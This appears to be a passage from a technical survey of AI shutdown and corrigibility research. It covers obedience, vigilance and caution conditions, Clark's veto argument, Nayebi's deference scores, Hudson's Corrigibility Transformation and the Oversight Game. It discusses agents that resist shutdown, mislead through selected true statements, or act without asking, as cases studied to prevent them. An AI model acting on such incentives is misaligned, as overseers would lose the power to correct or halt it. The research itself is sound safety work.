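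When non-obstruction holds for a long enough list of changes in the human's values and behaviour, its guarantee about results becomes a guarantee about power. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every such change that leaves the human as vigilant as before. In this sense, shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy.

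One direction of the proof reuses the argument above, since changing what the human wants does not affect whether the system obeys. For the other direction, if the system sometimes disobeys or the human sometimes fails to ask, we can choose values that give a huge loss in exactly those cases, as with the harmful task that loses 50. The human would then have been better off if the system had shut down.

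| Property | Can the human force a halt? | What it promises about results |
|---|---|---|
| shutdown instructability | yes | no expected loss |
| weak shutdown instructability | not necessarily, though actual requests work | no expected loss |
| shutdown alignment with caution | not necessarily | no expected loss |
| non-obstruction for a fixed list of values | not necessarily | no worse than shutdown for any values on the list |
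| non-obstruction for all changes that preserve vigilance | yes | no worse than shutdown, which may itself be costly |

### How much influence to allow

The conditions suggest designing a system to maximise task performance, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt show that this works if at least one policy meets all three. However, vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human. A designer who could specify that could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need for an off switch. The theorem is therefore more useful as a target for methods that limit deception or side effects than as a way to build a system.

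Researchers also disagree about whether a system may encourage people to shut it down. In Elliott Thornley's version of the problem, a system must neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it. Vigilance is one-sided in the same way, since it rules out too few requests but allows too many. That makes sense if an unnecessary shutdown does little harm, but a system that prompted hospital staff to turn it off during every operation would be harmful.

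Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that giving a system benevolent goals would not protect people's veto. An agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected can expect to achieve less of that goal if people might override it. Caring about human welfare would give it a reason not to harm people, but they could be well off without ever using their veto. In the extreme case, people would formally have a veto, but using it would have no effect, like the switch on the reassuring machine.

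Clark adds that a goal that sums everyone's welfare may give little weight to the people who hold the veto. If ten overseers act for ten million people, their welfare is about a millionth of the total. The argument assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and regards its goal as settled. Clark accepts that people disagree about how common such agents will be, and that an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to defer.

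### What newer designs guarantee

Nayebi aims for a system that always leaves the final decision to a human. An assistant can act at once, wait for approval, or shut itself down. It receives separate scores for deferring to the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task, with weights that decrease in that order. If there is only one round and the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant waits for approval, says only true things, and leaves the switch as likely to work as before, so a switch that fails 10% of the time would still do so.

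This design alone doesn't ensure good results. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To show that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions from Carey and Everitt, vigilance and caution. The truthfulness score makes vigilance more plausible but can't guarantee it, because a selection of true statements can still mislead.

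Nayebi bounds the chance that, over several rounds, the assistant ever acts without approval, lies, or does something irreversible, allowing for errors in the learned scores. The assumptions are very restrictive. One requires a margin, itself smaller than the fourth weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. None of the first three weights is smaller than the fourth, so this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent hardly plans ahead. The bound also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, and over ten rounds it multiplies the error terms by more than 400 million.

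Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. A randomised algorithm can check this efficiently over a limited number of steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) removes the incentive to resist shutdown or a change of goal. The method lets the agent refuse such updates without penalty, then rewards every action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses updates, and a detour that prevents anyone from sending an update is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting updates scores 10.1, more than any alternative.

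Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on what the agent's goals are. Until someone requests an update, the agent does as well as it would have with its original goal, provided that the effects of its actions don't depend on which goal it has. In an extended version, the agent also has no incentive to create incorrigible agents, but its designers must know which actions would create them.

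This agent can refuse to shut down, so the human's power to halt it depends on the agent acting optimally for its new goal. The theorem also concerns incentives, not the effects that matter for vigilance. Hudson acknowledges that an agent might prevent a shutdown by accident, and that serious damage may occur before anyone asks for one. Of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, the method itself addresses only obedience, while vigilance and caution depend on the original goal.

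*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does not let the human force a halt. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks the human, while the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks. The human is therefore in the same position as robot *b* in scenario 1 of the gate example, whose command counts only when robot *a* delegates.

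Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting on its own instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The theorem assumes a *potential game*, in which the two players share a quantity Φ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value when that player alone changes strategy. So if the agent gains by not asking, Φ rises. The human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy, and they assume that this term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. The human's value therefore can't fall.

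In the simplest case, both players have the same reward and the result is immediate. If their rewards differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, that is a loss of up to 4, compared with a total of 20 for a reward of 1 on every step.

For a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and the effort of oversight, Overman and Bayati also prove that if any pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight. Neither player can reduce this effort by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. This guarantee covers what the two can achieve together, and it no longer holds if the agent stops asking when it should.

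*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that the original game gives both players full information. In practice, a robot that has inspected its workspace may know of dangers its supervisor can't see. In the newer model, the AI therefore has private knowledge about its proposals, and the human has private knowledge about their own preferences.
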